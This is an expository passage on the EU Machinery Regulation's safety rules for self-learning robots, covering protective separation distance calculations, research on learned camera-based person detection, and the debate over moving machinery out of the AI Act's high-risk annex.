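Annex III of the Regulation lists essential health and safety requirements, and its section 1.2.1 covers control systems. Some of the rules there apply to every machine, whether or not it learns. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase.

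Suppose a packing robot stops when a person comes within 1.2 metres. It is allowed to learn a quicker way to pick up boxes, but it can't shorten the stopping distance by itself, even if several months of data show that people almost never come closer than 0.8 metres and that a shorter distance would avoid many false trips. The manufacturer would have to revise the risk assessment first.

The regulation sets further requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

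These requirements are binding, whereas the AI Act mentions "predetermined boundaries" only in a recital. But the Machinery Regulation doesn't specify how large a movement space may be. The manufacturer defines the space and could carelessly make it too large. An inspector can still test whether a machine leaves the space, which is easier than judging whether a system is "as resilient as possible".

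Engineers can enforce a movement space with software outside the learned controller, because sensors in a robot's joints show where the arm is. The software has to act before the arm reaches the boundary. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the controller reacts in 0.1 seconds and braking takes another 0.3 seconds, the arm travels

1 × 0.1 + (1 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.25 m

after the trip point. The defined task is much harder to enforce, because a robot can do the wrong task without breaking any numerical limit.

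It is also unclear which machines are "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of the term. A robot that keeps learning in the factory must surely count, but it is less clear whether a robot counts if its neural network stopped learning before it left the manufacturer. One recital describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions, and another mentions an "intended evolution" of behaviour, both of which suggest continuing change. However, Intertek expects the term to be read much more broadly than many engineers would assume.

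According to a summary by the European Parliament, an independent body must assess safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning. Manufacturers can avoid this requirement by using a conventional sensor for the safety function, so they have a reason to keep machine learning out of that part of the machine.

### How near a person may come

For a robot that works near people, the most important limit is often the distance at which it must stop. The usual method is speed and separation monitoring, in which a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows down or stops early enough to be at rest before that person can reach it. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes how the 2025 edition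 of ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard, took over much of that specification. Robot manufacturers follow part 1 of ISO 10218, and the companies that install robots follow part 2.

The minimum distance is called the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as

*S* = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r.

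For example, suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*_h | The person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| *S*_r | The robot's travel before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
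| *S*_s | The robot's braking distance | (1 × 0.3) / 2 | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a hand or arm may reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| *Z*_d + *Z*_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Assumed | 0.10 m |

The robot must therefore start to stop when the person is still

0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19 m

away. This is the same kind of calculation as the trip point of the heated vessel, with distance instead of temperature.

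More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's movement. The calculation assumes a speed of 1.6 metres per second, the worst-case walking speed in ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds. The robot would then have to trip at 1.75 metres, and a trip at 1.19 metres would be too late.

The required distance depends strongly on the robot's speed. With the same braking rate, a robot moving at 2 metres per second takes 0.6 seconds to stop and needs 2.22 metres, while one moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.79 metres. A robot that slows down as a person approaches can therefore keep working at distances where a faster one would have to stop.

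The calculation also assumes that a stopped robot is safe. Annex III requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which is difficult for a robot that has to balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a system that halts a humanoid robot on a stop signal while keeping it balanced. The signal goes to software on the robot's ordinary computer, which is not safety-rated, and that software has to command the walking software to start the halt. If the computer has failed, the robot may not stop safely even when the sensor correctly detects a person.

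### What stopping costs

Many robot cells use a laser scanner with two zones. The robot runs at full speed when nobody is in the outer zone, slows down as a person crosses it, and stops when the person enters the inner zone. The scanner cannot distinguish someone who has come to work with the robot from someone who is only walking past.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* why an intermediate size is best for the inner zone. A large zone allows the robot to move fast, but passers-by trigger it often. Shrinking the zone makes this less frequent but requires the robot to run more slowly or brake harder.

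Suppose a robot loses 20 seconds at each stop. In a busy cell, a large zone causes 12 stops an hour, which take up 6.7% of the time. A smaller zone causes 3 stops, or 1.7%, but slows the robot's work by 4%, so the total loss is 5.7% and the smaller zone is slightly better. In a quiet cell, the large zone might cause 3 stops an hour and the smaller zone one. The losses are then 1.7% and 4.6%, so the large zone is better.

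The researchers, from the Fraunhofer institute for manufacturing engineering in Stuttgart, used a learned camera system to record where people walked in two working factory cells over several shifts. Software then replayed these movements against several possible zones and counted the stops each would have caused. In one cell, the software recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

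The camera only produced recommendations, which a safety engineer reviewed, and the laser scanner still stopped the robot. A camera error could therefore lead to a poor recommendation but couldn't switch off the protection, and the companies allowed the tests only on this condition. This arrangement also fits the Machinery Regulation, because a person sets the new limit in a risk assessment. But the companies were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed acceptance tests, because any change requires a new assessment. A rule that prevents a machine from loosening its own limits can also leave an inefficient limit in place for years.

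Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of stops by changing how the robot moves. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers in simulations that lasted 15,000 seconds and used the same recorded human movements. The robot completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task under a standard separation rule, which kept it exactly on its path, and 994 with a filter that predicted the person's movement and let the robot swerve.

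The swerving robot strayed far from its path, however, and could have hit other equipment. The researchers therefore built a third controller that limits how far each joint may depart from the planned path. Its average deviation was 63% smaller than the swerving robot's. If the controller cannot find a safe command, it brakes as hard as it can and temporarily widens the limit. A manufacturer that used this controller would have to define a movement space large enough for these emergency deviations as well as for normal work.

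### When a learned camera measures the distance

A learned vision system can tell a person from a trolley and locate a hand separately from a shoulder, so the robot does not have to treat every object as a whole person. Using such a system also changes the values in the separation formula. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tested four methods with a depth camera. Across the methods, the longest delay between an event and the robot's response ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds, during which a person walks 0.49 to 1.30 metres.

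If the reaction time in the earlier example rises from 0.1 to 0.305 seconds, the separation distance increases from 1.19 to 1.72 metres, and at 0.812 seconds it is 3.04 metres. These figures are somewhat too high, because the measured delays already include the time the robot needs to slow down. The position errors also grow. The most accurate method was wrong by up to about 15 centimetres in depth, and the simplest by up to 77 centimetres in one direction.

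The most accurate method had the longest delay but still allowed the quickest work. The robot tightened three screws in 22.8 seconds on average, compared with 27.0 seconds when a laser scanner controlled its speed. The robot slowed down near the worker instead of stopping. The experiment had only one participant and one task. Faster computers will reduce the delay. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports a median processing time of 66 milliseconds on newer hardware, although a safety calculation has to use the worst-case time.

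A larger separation distance can make up for delays and position errors, but not for a person the system fails to detect. Bricher and Müller found that one of their methods did not recognise people at all in certain poses. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) measured how much such failures matter by running an off-the-shelf detector on recordings of pedestrians and placing simulated robots in the scenes. The detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other.

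A simulated robot was supposed to stop when a pedestrian came within half a metre. With the most accurate method of locating the people it had detected, the system missed 57% of the dangerous moments in the first scene and 78% in the second, mostly because it had not detected the person. The researchers also tried a much more cautious rule, which ignores depth and stops the robot for anyone roughly in line with it. This rule missed no dangerous moments when given the pedestrians' true positions, but with the camera it missed 39% in the first scene and 71% in the second, and about five in six of its stops were unnecessary.

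These recordings came from raised cameras looking down on pedestrians, a view the detector handles badly, so the rates don't apply to a factory. But a detector in a factory would also produce the same output for a missed person as for an empty room. The robot can't simply stop whenever the camera detects nobody, because then it could never work alone.

Thumm and colleagues tried to put a reliable limit on the prediction error. Their system predicts where each of a person's joints will be over the next fraction of a second and draws a sphere around each prediction. The researchers compared earlier predictions with people's true positions and made the spheres large enough to contain the true position 99.99% of the time. The robot plans a stop along with every movement, and makes the movement only if it could stop without touching the space the person might occupy.

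The predicted space was typically 7.6 times smaller than under the standard assumption that a person may move at 2 metres per second in any direction, so the robot can work much closer to people. The researchers estimate at most 9.5 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, which is just within the range for performance level d, a reliability class that engineers commonly require for collaborative robots. The standard assumption gave a rate about six times lower, so some of the extra working space came from reduced safety.

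The estimate is also hard to generalize, because all the test movements came from one person and the researchers simulated that person's position around the robot. The system assumes that exactly one person is always present and treats an image without a person as unfamiliar. This keeps it from mistaking a missed person for an empty room, but it would not suit a factory where people come and go. The researchers call the failure rate "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. The standard also requires protection against common-cause failures, and their system has a single channel with no backup. In tests with a real robot, the arm always stopped before the person could reach it, but the paper doesn't give the number of tests.

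When an image looks unfamiliar, the system briefly continues with its earlier predictions. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but the 99.99% figure was not calibrated for reused predictions. Annex III requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command, so a manufacturer would have to show that a device working from earlier predictions is still fully effective, which could be difficult.

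Annex III also requires moving parts to stop if a component of a protective device is missing or fails. A broken camera cable is easy to detect, but a neural network that misses a person shows no sign of failure. One solution is to keep a laser scanner to stop the robot and use the camera only to slow it further, so the camera system creates no new danger if it misses someone. But the camera then can't let the robot work faster near people, which is the main reason to install one.

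### Machinery's move out of the AI Act

Until July 2026, an AI system that detected people near a robot could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft, so most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery.

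The European Commission must instead write them into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by the legislators. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that they must also provide a level of protection consistent with the Act.

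In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that follows them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. This helps very little with shutdown limits, because there is not yet even a draft of the AI Act's robustness standard. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that a separate request for standards on AI in machinery will follow.

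The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplicate work. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Under the old arrangement, its manufacturer might have had to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under the other. The cost of duplicate assessment matters in this industry because about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized. A single assessment also makes technical sense, because the right separation distance depends on both the robot's brakes and the camera.

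### The dispute over a gap in protection

Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the change leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection until the new rules are ready. They say standards can't fill the gap because a standard explains how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The amendment's recitals support this point by listing three articles that let companies build AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems.

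The objection is weaker for the period before 2 August 2028, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products until that date. If machinery had stayed in Section A, those requirements would have started to apply on the same day that the delegated acts are due to apply. Any loss of protection before then comes from the postponement, which also affects other products, and not from the move.

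Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. They overlook the rules on movement space and learned changes, which apply from January 2027. But they are right that the Regulation has nothing like the AI Act's requirements on training data. A detector trained mostly on people standing upright might miss a worker who is kneeling or uses a wheelchair, and limiting the robot's movement space would not reveal this.

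In one example, a forklift truck's AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise one of the driver's colleagues. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Annex III would help only partly. Its duty to record safety decisions applies only if the truck counts as self-evolving, and the records serve solely to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law. The Regulation gives the driver and the union's safety representative no right to see them.

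The strongest part of the objection concerns a possible delay by the Commission. Under the old arrangement, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to machinery automatically. Now they depend on a delegated act that the European Parliament or the Council can block within two months, or four if either extends the period. The Commission would have to send them the act by the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting its deadline. If it misses the deadline or one of them objects, the AI Act's own requirements do not come back into effect for machinery. The limits in section 1.2.1 would still apply, but the rules on training data would be delayed.
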